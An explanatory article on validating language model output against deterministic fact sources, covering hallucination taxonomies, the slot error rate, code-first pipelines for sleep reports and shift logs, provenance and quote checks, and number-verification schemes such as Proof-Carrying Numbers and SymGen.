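# Checking language model output against a deterministic source: validators, hallucination rates and generic answers

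## What it means to check a text against a source of facts

Many software products compute facts with ordinary program code and then use a language model to put them into words. For example, a shop's database holds an order, and a model writes the message to the customer. The code returns the same facts for the same input. The model may word them differently each time, and it sometimes writes a wrong figure even when its input contains the right one. Some developers therefore add a check that compares the text with the computed facts before anyone reads it. The idea is older than today's models and comes from research on data-to-text generation, which turns tables and records into sentences.

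The *deterministic source* is the software or record that supplies the facts and serves as the authority for the text. The *fact set* is the values, names and relations that the text may use from that source. A *claim* is a statement in the text that can be checked on its own. The *validator* accepts, rejects or changes the model's output before it reaches the user. It may be a few lines of matching code, a trained classifier, or an *LLM judge* (a second language model that scores the first one's output).

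*Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) describes the first half of this arrangement at the sleep-technology company Eight Sleep. Code compares a night's measurements with the user's history, chooses which measurement to mention and decides which explanations the logged evidence allows. A model phrases the result only after these steps. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) adds the validator. An optimiser picks one to three credit cards for a household, a model explains the choice, and a rule-based checker examines every claim in the explanation. Both papers report offline experiments.

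A small invented case shows what such a check has to deal with. A shop's database holds an order with two items, a desk lamp and a pack of bulbs, a total of $84.20 and a shipping date of 3 December. On 4 December the customer asks about the order. Here are five answers a model might write:

| Answer | Compared with the order record |
|---|---|
| "Your desk lamp and bulbs shipped on 3 December. The total is $84.20." | Correct and complete |
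| "Your desk lamp and bulbs shipped on 3 December. The total is $82.40." | Altered total |
| "Your desk lamp and bulbs shipped on 3 December and will arrive on Saturday. The total is $84.20." | Added arrival day |
| "Your order of a desk lamp and bulbs came to $84.20." | Missing date |
| "Your order is on its way." | Nothing wrong, and almost nothing in it |

### Faithful to the record, or true

*Faithfulness* is a text's agreement with the fact set, and *factuality* is its agreement with the world. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of eleven kinds of error in generated text, makes the same distinction, but under its definition a text is also unfaithful if it ignores its instructions or contradicts itself.

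An answer can be faithful to the record and still be false if the record is wrong. Suppose a shop took $10 off at checkout and charged the customer's card $74.20, but failed to save the discount. An answer that gives the total as $84.20 is false, but a validator will pass it because it checks only whether the answer matches the record. People who build these checks tend to be open about this limit. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal for verifying the figures in a model's answers, Solatorio (2025) disclaims any guarantee that the underlying dataset is "true". Cheng and colleagues likewise measure how well the text preserves the output of their reference system, not whether it is good medical advice. If their selection rule highlights an unimportant measurement, a model that repeats the choice gets full marks.

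Solatorio cites an experiment in which a model received an altered drug dosage and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. This is alarming even when the new value is better, because the text no longer matches the record and nobody decided that it should differ. It is better to fix a wrong total in the database than to rely on the model to correct it, because the next message and the refund desk will then use the corrected figure too.

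A statement can also be true but absent from the source, as when a message promises delivery on Saturday, the order record gives no arrival day, and the parcel does arrive then. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call this a *factual hallucination*. One of their examples is a summary that dates a London mayoral election to 2016 when the news article never gives the year. They defend additions that improve the summary and agree with background knowledge, but acknowledge that researchers had reached no consensus. Their own data fits poorly with this defence, since annotators judged more than 90% of the added material in the summaries to be erroneous. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a model today would guess the arrival day correctly. Even so, there is little reason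 to allow such guesses in an order message, because a validator that has only the order record can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one, and the customer may stay at home for the delivery. Xu and colleagues include data-to-text generation among the tasks where the output should reflect the input without adding, omitting or altering any details.

### Contradiction, addition and omission

A *hallucinated claim* is one that the fact set contradicts or does not support. The total of $82.40 is a contradiction because the record gives a different total. The Saturday arrival is an unsupported addition because the record has no arrival field. A software check can find the wrong total by looking up the right one, but to find the added arrival day it must first detect that the sentence contains a claim with no matching field in the record.

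Researchers often call these two kinds *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026), for example, defines intrinsic errors as contradicting the source and extrinsic errors as introducing unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues had earlier defined intrinsic hallucinations slightly differently, as misusing material that is in the source, whether or not the source contradicts the result. By their definition, a message that moved the 3 December date from shipping to payment would count as intrinsic even if the record held no payment date. The terms "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" avoid this ambiguity.

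Contradiction is also the kind of error with the clearest legal consequences. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, the airline's website chatbot told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight, but the policy on the airline's web page ruled this out. The Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for both the chatbot and the web page, and ordered it to pay the passenger $812.02.

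An omission is a relevant fact that the text leaves out, like the shipping date in the fourth answer. Xu and colleagues count omission as hallucination when the task calls for a complete account. It is probably clearer to count it separately, because an omission adds no false statement and checking the claims in the text won't reveal it.

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, check whether a text mentions all and only the input facts. They use a model that judges whether one passage follows from another, and they run it in both directions. First they check whether each fact follows from the text. "The order shipped on 3 December" does not follow from the fourth answer, so the date is missing. Then they check whether the text follows from all the facts together. The answer with the Saturday arrival fails this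 test. As they note, the first test only makes sense if the text is supposed to convey every fact. If a product deliberately mentions only a few of the facts, a developer should either drop that test or run it against the chosen facts alone.

### The slot error rate

A simpler measure had been in use for some years. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built a system that told callers about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. Each message began as a short list of *slots*, such as name, area and price range, and the generator had to express them all. Wen and colleagues scored its sentences with the *slot error rate*:

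slot error rate = (p + q) / N

Here p is the number of missing slots, q the number of redundant ones, and N the number of slots in the input. The system used the slot error rate much as a validator works now. It produced many candidate sentences for each message and heavily penalized the slot error rate, which pushed the faulty sentences to the bottom of the ranking.

The order record has four slots: two items, a total and a date. The complete answer scores 0. The answer without the date has p = 1 and scores 1/4, as does the one that adds the Saturday arrival, where q = 1. The answer with the altered total scores 2/4 if the formula is applied literally to the finished sentence, because the right total is missing and a spurious one has appeared. The original system hardly faced this problem, because its generator wrote placeholders for most values and software filled them in afterwards. *Evaluating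 the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019), which covers a competition on restaurant descriptions, adds one term for wrong values and another for repetitions, so the altered total scores 1/4. The score is the number of errors divided by the number of slots, so it can exceed one when a long output describes a short record, as *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) points out for a similar formula.

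A single number like this doesn't show how serious each error is. The later formula counts the altered total, the invented arrival day and the missing date equally, though a customer would hardly treat them alike. The original version also relied on exact matching, which Wen and colleagues knew could not handle yes-or-no slots. If the order record had a field "gift wrap: no", there would be no fixed string to search for in the message.

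The old measure did count omissions. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser found that missing information was the most common fault among the competing systems, and systems that hallucinated less tended to leave out more. More recent evaluations often cover only what the text contains. Merimi and colleagues, for instance, list as a limitation that their error categories do not quantify omissions.

How "Your order is on its way" scores depends on this choice. The parcel left the day before, so the sentence contradicts nothing and adds nothing, and a check for hallucinated claims passes it. It also mentions none of the four slots and scores 4/4, the worst result of the five. Such a text is a *generic answer*, one that would fit many other inputs about as well as the one it was written for. Its *specificity*, the extent to which it depends on the particular input, is close to zero. A *swap test* shows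 this by pairing the sentence with another customer's shipped order. The sentence fits that order just as well, whereas the complete answer would have the wrong items, date and total.

A generic answer is sometimes good enough, such as when the customer only asked whether the parcel had left. But if a developer counts only hallucinated claims, the error rate will fall as the messages include less information, which creates an incentive to make them generic. Counting slots guards against this for an order with four fields, but advice or feedback usually has no agreed list of slots to count.

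### What happens when a claim fails

Finding a fault in a text is a separate step from acting on it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a service that tests text against formal rules. Its documentation, *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, says that the service only reports findings and that the developer's application has to determine what to do with them. *Error and Remediation*, from the manual for the validator library Guardrails AI, lists several possible actions. The mildest is to log the failure and let the text through.

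The validator can drop the failed claim and show the rest, as Gupta's checker does. In the order example, dropping the sentence with $82.40 leaves the customer with the items and the date, so the answer omits the amount instead of contradicting the source. That is usually an improvement, though if every claim fails there is nothing left to show.

The system can also run a *repair pass*, in which it sends the rejected text back to the model with the validator's error messages, for instance that $82.40 does not match the recorded total, and asks for another attempt. This takes another model call and may not work, so the AWS documentation advises limiting the number of rounds. The second attempt can also pass just because it says less than the first, since a validator that looks only for hallucinated claims would accept "Your order is on its way".

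A *template fallback* replaces the model's text with fixed wording that software fills from the fact set: "Items: desk lamp, bulbs. Shipped: 3 December. Total: $84.20." Unless the template has a bug, the message reproduces the record exactly, and it is not generic in the sense above because the values change with every order. The traditional reason for using a model instead is that templates are dull. Wen and colleagues complained of the "rather stilted" and repetitive output of rule-based systems. I doubt this is a strong enough reason for a four-field order message. Even for longer explanations, the benefit still has to be shown, and Gupta acknowledges not having compared the model's explanations with a template.

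The remaining options are to withhold the answer or to show it with a warning. If the answer is withheld, the user gets nothing or a notice that no verified answer is available. Solatorio's protocol still displays a number that fails the check, but marks it with a warning indicator. AWS's example of a rewriting loop similarly returns the best available response with a warning once the rounds run out. Showing the answer with a warning preserves information that may be right, but the reader has to notice the warning and know what it covers.

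### Two ways for a validator to be wrong

A validator can miss hallucinated claims and flag faithful ones. Its *catch rate* is the share of hallucinated claims it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of faithful claims it flags. A shop validator that compares only amounts and calendar dates would miss a hallucinated "will arrive on Saturday". One that requires the exact characters "84.20" would reject "just under $85", which is accurate and might be what a person would say.

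Dušek and Kasner report both kinds of mistake in checks of restaurant descriptions. A hand-written script missed the phrase "with full service", which was not supported by the data, because the phrase matched none of the facts the script looked for. Their own language-based check caught such phrases but failed to recognize some reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price range below £20.

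How often a check errs also depends on who wrote the text. The hand-written script flagged every faulty description from one generator, and Dušek and Kasner's accuracy and precision figures imply that it raised a false alarm on well under 1% of the sound ones. It also flagged every faulty description written by people, whose wording varied more, but there the figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 19%. Current language models vary their wording too, so a rule that works very well on one model's stock phrases may do noticeably worse after a change of model or prompt. Loosening the rule has a drawback as well. For numbers, Solatorio notes that permissive matching verifies more of them but earns less trust than strict matching.

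The AWS service doesn't check text without the right markers around it, and the request still succeeds with no error message. A verdict of "valid" covers only the claims that the service translated into logic, so a developer has to look at the list of untranslated claims to know how much of the answer the verdict applies to.

Because of both kinds of error, the *rejection rate*, the share of claims or answers that a validator rejects, can be well above or below the *hallucination rate*, the share that are hallucinated. If the shop's validator rejects one message in ten, the model may be inventing totals, or it may be writing accurate approximations such as "just under $85".

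## Sleep reports and shift logs, where code computes the facts and a model writes the words

Besides using a validator to catch a model's errors, a developer can prevent errors by leaving the model less to decide. Cheng and colleagues tested how much this helps in their sleep pipeline, Think Fast, Talk Smart, by handing its decisions to a model one at a time and counting the errors that followed.

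### How the sleep pipeline builds a report

The pipeline produces a short report on one night, with a title, a main finding, a suggestion, possible causes and data for a chart. For the night of 23 February 2026 it worked roughly like this:

1. Code put the readings into a fixed format. They included 7 hours 50 minutes of sleep and a heart rate variability (HRV, the variation in the time between heartbeats) of 34.2 milliseconds.
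2. Code compared the readings with the user's recent history. The baseline HRV was 41.3, so this one was 17% lower.
3. A ranking rule chose HRV as the measurement to report.
4. An evidence gate decided which causes the user's log supported. The candidates were alcohol, stress, sickness and fever.
5. Code packed the chosen facts into a short handoff for the model, including the comparison "34.2 vs 41.3 ms (-17%)".
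6. A single model call wrote the text: "Your HRV dropped to 34 ms, down 17% from your baseline."

In the last step, the model may copy the causes it receives, but it may not add others or recalculate any number. Code then assembles the finished report.

### What the experiment measured

The experiment used 280 nights from 20 users and six models, ranging from the very cheap GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Software scored the reports on four measures:

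- *Schema error* is the share of reports that software cannot read or that don't fit the required format.
- *Numeric error* is the share of numeric claims that are hallucinated. One report said that 5 hours 47 minutes of sleep was "down 1h 38m from your average". The average was 6 hours 56 minutes, so the correct difference was 1 hour 9 minutes.
- *Selection error* is the share of reports that highlight a different measurement from the one the product's rule requires.
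- *Attribution error* is the share of reports that name a cause the logged evidence does not support.

For comparison, each model also did the whole job in one call. The *zero-shot* version of the prompt contained the raw data, the output format and the same rules in words. The *few-shot* version had tables of measurements, worked examples, explicit selection rules and instructions to keep to the given numbers. These are the results, averaged over the six models:

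| Version | Numeric error | Selection error | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| One call, zero-shot | 24.5% | 80.2% | 11.2% |
| One call, few-shot | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |
| Model does the comparison | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Model chooses the measurement | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
| Model decides on the causes | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Model writes the handoff | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |

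The pipeline's numeric error stayed at or below 2.0% with every model. The few-shot prompt eliminated format errors, which had reached 32.5% with Sonnet 4.6 in the zero-shot version, but it raised numeric error with four of the six models. Numeric error rose from 15.5% to 38.9% with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and fell from 54.2% to 3.4% with GPT-5 nano.

The pipeline's perfect selection score is nearly automatic, because code applies the same rule that the scoring uses. That score is less informative than the results for models given the rule in their prompt, which broke it on about two nights in three. In the few-shot version, every model broke it on between 63% and 71% of nights, regardless of price. Because the rates are so similar, the prompt's wording of the rule may be partly responsible.

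In the full results, the few-shot baseline cost slightly less than the pipeline with all six models, although the abstract also describes the pipeline as cheaper than both baselines. With Sonnet 4.6, the few-shot baseline cost 1.89 cents a night and the pipeline cost 2.18 cents, so the reason to choose the pipeline is its accuracy.

### Handing over one step at a time

The last four rows of the table come from what Cheng and colleagues call *layer replacement*. Code performs every step before the replaced one, a model produces that step's output in the format the rest of the pipeline uses, and another model call writes the report. This is a fairer test than deleting the step, because the model has one limited task and doesn't have to compensate for missing information while writing.

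When a model did the comparison, numeric error rose to 16.9% and selection error rose to 41.3%. Ordinary code still applied the ranking rule, so selection error presumably rose because the comparisons it ranked were wrong.

When a model chose the causes, the share of reports with an unsupported cause rose to 24.5%. Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the six, had the highest rate at 43.6%, and GPT-5 nano had the lowest at 10.3%. So a developer can't count on a stronger model to fix this. None of the six is among the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold today.

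The handoff result is less obvious because code had already computed the right numbers, chosen the measurement and settled the causes. A model only had to rewrite them as a brief for the call that writes the report, yet numeric error rose from 0.7% to 4.8%. Attribution error also rose, to 10.7%, but this is weaker evidence against the model-written handoff because attribution error was also between 7% and 9% when a model did only the comparison or only the choice of measurement. Something the replacement setups have in common may cause most of it. The numeric result alone is a good reason to let code write the brief, especially since this code is usually easy to write.

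Selection error and attribution error measure whether reports follow the product's own rules, not whether the advice is good. For example, a cause can pass the evidence gate without having affected the person's sleep. Numeric error applies only to reports that contain numbers, so a vague report with no numbers can't fail on it.

The measures also largely miss what a report leaves out. The finished February report lists alcohol, stress and fever but omits sickness, and none of the measures counts a dropped cause as an error. Such an omission hardly matters in a sleep report, but a missing entry could be the most serious error in a log that the next crew at an industrial site relies on.

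### Valid format, missing content

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026), a blog post by Viktor Ciroski, describes a prototype that summarized shift logs for dashboards, compliance checks and the incoming crew. The developers gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary in JSON, a text format that software can read.

Every summary was valid JSON, but none met the *data contract*, which requires some content in each section that the dashboards and crews depend on. Some sections lacked their fields and others held empty lists. The affected sections varied from one summary to the next, and the developers could find no pattern. A crew member reading one of these summaries could not tell whether the shift had been uneventful or its record had been lost.

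A summary can also have all its sections and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models whose output fitted the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), three people checked 100 examples of data that GPT-5 nano had extracted from web pages. The structure was correct in all of them by construction, but the checkers changed 272 of the 858 values. Checking the format takes little work and is worthwhile because broken output can crash the software that reads it, but the values need to be checked too.

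### The field registry and the four passes

The Microsoft developers then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value was already in the log. More than half were. Times, entry numbers, the operator's severity ratings and the original descriptions only needed copying. The remaining fields needed interpretation, such as whether a problem was still active or which follow-up tasks a handover note implied. The developers turned the spreadsheet into a *field registry*, a file that marks each field as one for code or one for the model. Sorting the fields took hours, but the developers did not check the result with people who work with such logs.

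The new system has four passes:

1. Code copies the deterministic fields from the log and puts the events in chronological order.
2. A model decides which section of the summary each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation. Each answer carries the number of the log entry it refers to.
3. Code merges the model's answers with the copied fields, using the entry numbers to match them.
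4. A model links the conclusions in the finished summary to log entries and rates its confidence in each link. The post describes this pass as the newest and least validated.

Code builds each merged record from the original log entry and adds only the fields that the registry assigns to the model, so the model cannot overwrite source values. If an operator rated a pump fault as high severity and the model returned "low", the summary would still show the high rating, and the system would log the attempted change. In the developers' tests, the copied fields always matched the source.

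Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, tried the opposite with artificial maintenance orders for a rice plant. Fixed rules first extracted the facts from each order, and a model could then overrule them. The data deliberately included repairs with the work type "Preventive". The model often took that label literally, and 99 failure events disappeared from a set of 357. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 82.1% to 75.0%, but that is a difference of only two questions out of 28, so the lost failures are the stronger evidence. Raj's revised system keeps the rule's value when the model disagrees and moves the case up a queue for human review. The model may still fill some of the fields that the rules left empty.

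Replacing the model's values with source values protects only the fields that code copies. The model can still misclassify the pump fault or put it in the wrong section. It can also leave the fault out of every section, because the published merge code loops through only the entries that the model assigned to one. An omitted entry should still be in the timeline from the first pass. A few lines of code would catch the omission by comparing the entry numbers in the log with those in the sections.

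### Recording that there was nothing to report

The four-pass system at first met the data contract on 47% of 15 synthetic logs. The developers found that in every failing log the operator had recorded no system conditions. The code was supposed to write "nothing to report" in such cases, but it first looked for source records to confirm this, found none, and left the section empty. Elsewhere, the section was empty because the model had returned no follow-up tasks.

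The developers fixed this by making the system record the absence. If there are no conditions, the summary now includes an entry, timed at the start of the shift, that records what the system examined and that it found none. If there are no follow-up tasks, the entry gives the number of conditions and the length of the handover note that the system reviewed. A separate part of the output gives the status of every section, so that software can also tell an uneventful shift from a fault. These changes raised compliance from 7 of 15 logs to 11 (73%), and then to all 15. Compliance stayed at 100% when the developers switched to another model.

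The later gains came from handling empty sections properly and do not show that the model found more of what was in the logs. If it misses a task in the handover note, the summary will include a statement that the system identified no follow-ups, and it will still pass the compliance check. The recorded length of the note helps a little, because a reader may wonder why a long note produced no tasks. The developers also used synthetic logs to find and fix the faults, and the post has no results for real logs, which are probably messier.

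An empty log is also weak evidence that nothing happened, since a busy operator may not have written anything down. "No conditions logged" is therefore safer wording than "no conditions occurred", because it remains true even if the record is incomplete.

### When a model supplies the inputs

The sleep pipeline and the shift-log system both start from structured records. Many products have only documents, so their developers use a model to extract values from the text and ordinary code to compute a score from them. In *If an LLM Extracts the Inputs, Is Your Deterministic Score Really Deterministic?*, the pseudonymous blogger hexisteme (2026) objects that such a score is deterministic in name only, because the function returns the same score for the same inputs but those inputs come from the model.

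The objection is right, and medical calculators show how much it can matter. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a small model extracts values from patient notes and code computes the scores. In an offline test on 1,100 cases covering 55 calculators, the model extracted 97.47% of the inputs correctly, but only 86.73% of the final answers were right.

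Part of the gap arises because a calculator in this test needs about six inputs on average, and one wrong input can make the answer wrong. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved an extraction error. In one case, a patient's note mentioned atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the model failed to infer that the patient had the condition. As a result, the code returned a HEART score, which estimates cardiac risk, of 4 instead of 5, even though it applied the scoring rules correctly.

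The other 66 errors occurred even though every input was right. Another model had written the calculator code, and some of that code was wrong. One program checked whether a drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone", so it converted hydrocortisone doses as if they were cortisone. It returned 4.89 mg where the correct answer was 6.029 mg, and it would make the same mistake every time. A validator that checked a message to the doctor against this result would accept 4.89 mg as faithful. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the same limit in software that decides eligibility under legislation: a rules engine guarantees that it executes its rules correctly, but not that someone found the right legal text and translated it into the right rules.

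### What provenance checks can do

*Provenance* is the record of where a value came from. In the simplest provenance check, the model supplies a verbatim quote with every value, and code searches the source for that quote. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used this check to build a public database of plant and animal traits with about 5.5 million records. The check rejected 9.46% of candidate values because their quotes did not appear in the source text. These figures come from the production run, so they show that the check works at scale.

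Wang states that finding a quote in the source text does not prove that the quote supports the value. That text may also be wrong. Here a language model wrote it, so a verbatim quote shows only that the second model copied the first model's output.

A value can also come from the source but be reported under the wrong field. *VERDICT* (2026) reports a check of 235 numbers that a system had extracted from scientific articles. Of these, 231 appeared in the articles, but 15 of the 231 were under the wrong field. A search for the number alone would pass all 15. To catch them, a check also has to test whether the words around each number in the article fit the field.

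A model's own account of where its answer came from is also unreliable. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three models, all fairly old by now, to name the sentences behind an answer. They then repeated the question with only those sentences as the source. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Their method instead searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer. This gives a human checker much less to read, but the checker still has to read those sentences because the model may misread the same one twice.

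In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to fill in 76 fields from the records of a vibration test on satellite solar panels. Code then used some of these fields to decide at which frequencies the shaking should be gentler. Before running this code, the system checked units, physical plausibility, quotes, agreement with a second model and with the measurement files, and whether the prediction model suited the test.

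Five of the six checks caught one potentially serious error. A model had copied accelerations in metres per second squared and labelled them as multiples of gravity, which made every value almost ten times too large. Without the checks, the code would have finished normally and reduced the shaking over far too wide a range of frequencies.

Quote checks worked less well on their own. They missed omissions, because every quote in a list can be correct even when an item is missing. When Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one of the three test directions, the quotes still passed, and only comparison with a second model or the measurement files revealed the omission. Quote checks also raised many false alarms. Of the 61 values they removed, 53 were correct, usually removed because the model had shortened a quote or left part of it out.

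With all the checks and a retry for failed quotes, the final system stopped all 17 errors in the fields that the code used, 16 of them planted and one real. All 20 configurations that it accepted led to the same decisions as the reference configuration. But these results come from a single test campaign, and Wu and colleagues developed parts of the system on the same configurations. Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence when both are likely to misread a sentence in the same way. The measurement files are a better safeguard because they do not depend on anyone's reading of the text.

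The developer still has to decide what to do with a value that fails. Wu and colleagues stop the run if the code needs the value. For scores that rate things such as software libraries or suppliers, hexisteme suggests that unverified information may lower the score but never raise it. This is sensible when a low score only leads to more caution. A drug dose can be dangerous if it is too high or too low, so a person should check the patient's note.

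## Checking each number in answers about economic statistics and power grids

Solatorio's protocol, Proof-Carrying Numbers, checks each number in an answer just before the user sees it. The World Bank has built it into Data360 Chat, an assistant that looks up development statistics.

### From the record to the mark on the screen

Suppose a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The answer then takes this route:

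1. The model queries a data tool.
2. The tool returns a *claim record* with an identifier, the indicator (GDP growth), the country, the year, the value (5.7), the unit (percent) and details such as the dataset version.
3. The model writes a sentence and puts the number inside a tag that carries the record's identifier.
4. The *renderer*, the code that puts the answer on the screen, looks up the record and compares the two numbers under a matching rule.
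5. The renderer shows the number with or without a mark.

A tagged number that passes the check is *verified* and gets a badge, and one that fails is *flagged* and gets a warning. A number without a tag is *bare* and gets no mark, even if it is correct. The renderer works out the status itself, so a model can't produce a badge by writing a tick or the word "verified".

The World Bank's *Data analysis (Data360)*, a user guide, describes only two states, verified and unverified. Separating bare numbers from flagged ones would be more useful, because a flagged number is known to differ from its record, while a bare one may be accurate.

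The protocol depends on the model tagging its numbers in step 3. Solatorio's sample prompt makes the tags mandatory, but the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* acknowledges that models may not follow the format. If this happens often, most numbers will be unmarked and the badges will be of little use. Solatorio mentions "reasonable recall" in early experiments but gives no figures, so it is unclear how many numbers in a typical answer get checked.

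### When two numbers count as the same

The protocol offers four matching rules. Here x is the displayed number and v is the value in the record, 5.7 in the example:

- *Exact*: x = v. Only 5.7 passes.
- *Rounded*: x and v are equal after software rounds both to d decimals. With d = 1, 5.7 passes and 6 fails. With d = 0, 6 passes as well.
- *Alias*: x · s = v for some permitted scale s. If the developer permits a factor of 100, the proportion 0.057 passes.
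- *Tolerance*: x lies within max(δ, ρ|v|) of v, and the text includes a qualifier such as "about". With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, the margin is 0.5, because 5% of 5.7 is only 0.285. "About 6" then passes, but a plain "6" fails.

A developer can allow several rules at once, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them.

The exact rule works badly with this database because it flags reasonable rounding. The stored growth rate is 5.69201612823412, and in Solatorio's demonstration the renderer flagged the model's 5.69. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish a rule with their data, for example exact equality for drug doses and one decimal for growth rates. This is a good idea because the provider knows how precise the figures are. The protocol also lets the tag name a rule, but a developer should not leave that choice to the model, which could choose the loosest one.

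The alias rule requires exact equality after scaling. Solatorio's sample prompt gives the Philippines' 2020 GDP as $361,751,145,451.597. "362 billion" fails the alias rule because it is about $249 million too high, but "about 362 billion" can pass under the tolerance rule.

Rounding both numbers causes a more serious problem. With d = 0, a displayed 6.4 and the recorded 5.7 both round to 6, so a growth rate of 6.4% gets a badge, as would any displayed value from 5.5 up to just under 6.5. The rule can also reject a correct number. If the record holds 5.649, then 5.65 is correct to two decimals, but with d = 1 the displayed number rounds up to 5.7 and the record rounds down to 5.6.

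A better rule rounds only the record, to as many decimals as the answer shows. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) uses this rule for sensor alarms. If the answer gives a number x with d decimals and the recorded value is v, x passes if |x − v| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ. For the growth rate, the rule accepts 6, which differs from the record by 0.3 when 0.5 is allowed, and rejects 6.4, which differs by 0.7 when only 0.05 is allowed.

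*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a system for checking answers about company accounts, instead sets the margin by the source's precision, allowing half a unit in the last digit the company reported. Gupta's credit card checker is stricter and compares numbers character by character, so 2400.0 fails against 2400.00.

This is how the rules treat three ways of writing the growth rate when the record holds 5.7:

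| Rule | "5.70" | "6" | "6.4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same characters | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Same number | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Both rounded to whole numbers | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Record rounded to the digits written | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Within half a unit of the record's last digit | Accept | Reject | Reject |

For ordinary prose, the best default is probably to round the record to the number of decimals in the answer. This still rejects "about 2,000" for 1,985, because a number without decimals must be within 0.5 of the record. A developer can allow such phrases by adding a wider tolerance that applies only when the word "about" appears. The stricter margin makes more sense for accounts or doses, where a reader may copy the figure into another calculation.

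### What the verified badge guarantees

Solatorio proves several theorems about the protocol. The *soundness* theorem guarantees that every verified number matches a record in the claim set under the chosen rule. The *fail-closed* theorem guarantees that a number never counts as verified if it has no valid tag, refers to a record that doesn't exist or fails the comparison. Solatorio also proves that loosening the rule never removes a badge.

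The proofs are short because the renderer shows a badge only after a successful comparison. The guarantees are valid if the code has no bugs, but they are narrow. Soundness holds even when 6.4 gets a badge for a recorded 5.7, as long as the rule counts that as a match. "Fail-closed" also applies only to the badge. A number that fails the check stays on the screen, and a reader can easily overlook a missing badge in a long answer.

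The larger gap is that the check doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. The record includes the country, year and indicator, but the matching formulas use only the value and its unit. If the model writes "Consumer prices in Vietnam rose by 5.7% in 2023" and tags the number with the Philippine growth record, the renderer still gives it a badge because the number matches that record, even though the sentence is about a different country and indicator.

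In a milder example from Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", but nothing in the data it received described the figure as a projection. If the rule had allowed rounding to two decimals, the number would have received a badge even though calling it a projection was unsupported.

Solatorio warns that users may take the badge as a guarantee of the whole answer, and the World Bank's guide states that the badges are not "legal or audit sign-off". The interface can also show the record's details when the user points at a number. Users who check these details would notice if a number in a sentence about Vietnamese prices came from the record for "Philippines, GDP growth, 2024", but users who don't check would miss the mistake.

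### Numbers that match by accident

A simpler validator without tags collects every number in the fact set and accepts any number in the answer that matches one of them. This works acceptably for an order with one total, but less well as the fact set grows.

Suppose the source for a report contains 40 different whole percentages, and a check accepts any number that appears in the source. There are 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so one invented at random passes with probability 40/101, or about 40%. If the model invents three, the chance that all three pass is about 6%. If a tag ties the number to one record, a random whole percentage matches that record about 1% of the time.

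The true rate for a collection of numbers could well be higher than 40%, because models don't invent numbers at random. A model that makes up a growth rate is more likely to write 5% than 93%, and the real growth rates in the fact set are also mostly small. Loose rounding also makes false matches more likely, since each recorded value then covers several displayed ones. Some validators accept certain numbers whatever the source contains. Gupta's checker allows the integers from 0 to 3, so an invented "2" always passes.

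*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately a number in a text can be traced to its source by matching values. The test used summaries of basketball games, where the tables hold many small numbers. Software searched each summary for the value of every field in the table and linked each occurrence to that field. Only 35.4% of the links were right for summaries by one model and 46.1% for those by another. When the models named the field while writing, 99.8% and 99.5% of the references were right.

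That experiment shows how often the same value appears in several fields, and this repetition makes accidental matches likely. For example, a rebound count of 7 may also be a player's assist count. The experiment did not measure how often an invented number passes the check.

### Letting code insert the number

SymGen produced those accurate references. The model writes the name of a field where the value should go, and a parser replaces the name with the value from the data. For instance, the model writes a reference to the visiting team's city, and the reader sees "Portland". The model cannot change a digit because it never writes the value itself.

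This is a template that the model writes afresh for each case. In the *direct* version, the model writes the text and references together. In the *indirect* version, it first writes ordinary prose and then converts it, which takes roughly twice as many tokens. If a reference points to a missing field, the reader sees "undefined". If the parser can't process the text, the reader sees only a notice that the answer is unavailable. In the tests on biographies and basketball games, at most 4% of outputs contained an error of either kind. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models should do better.

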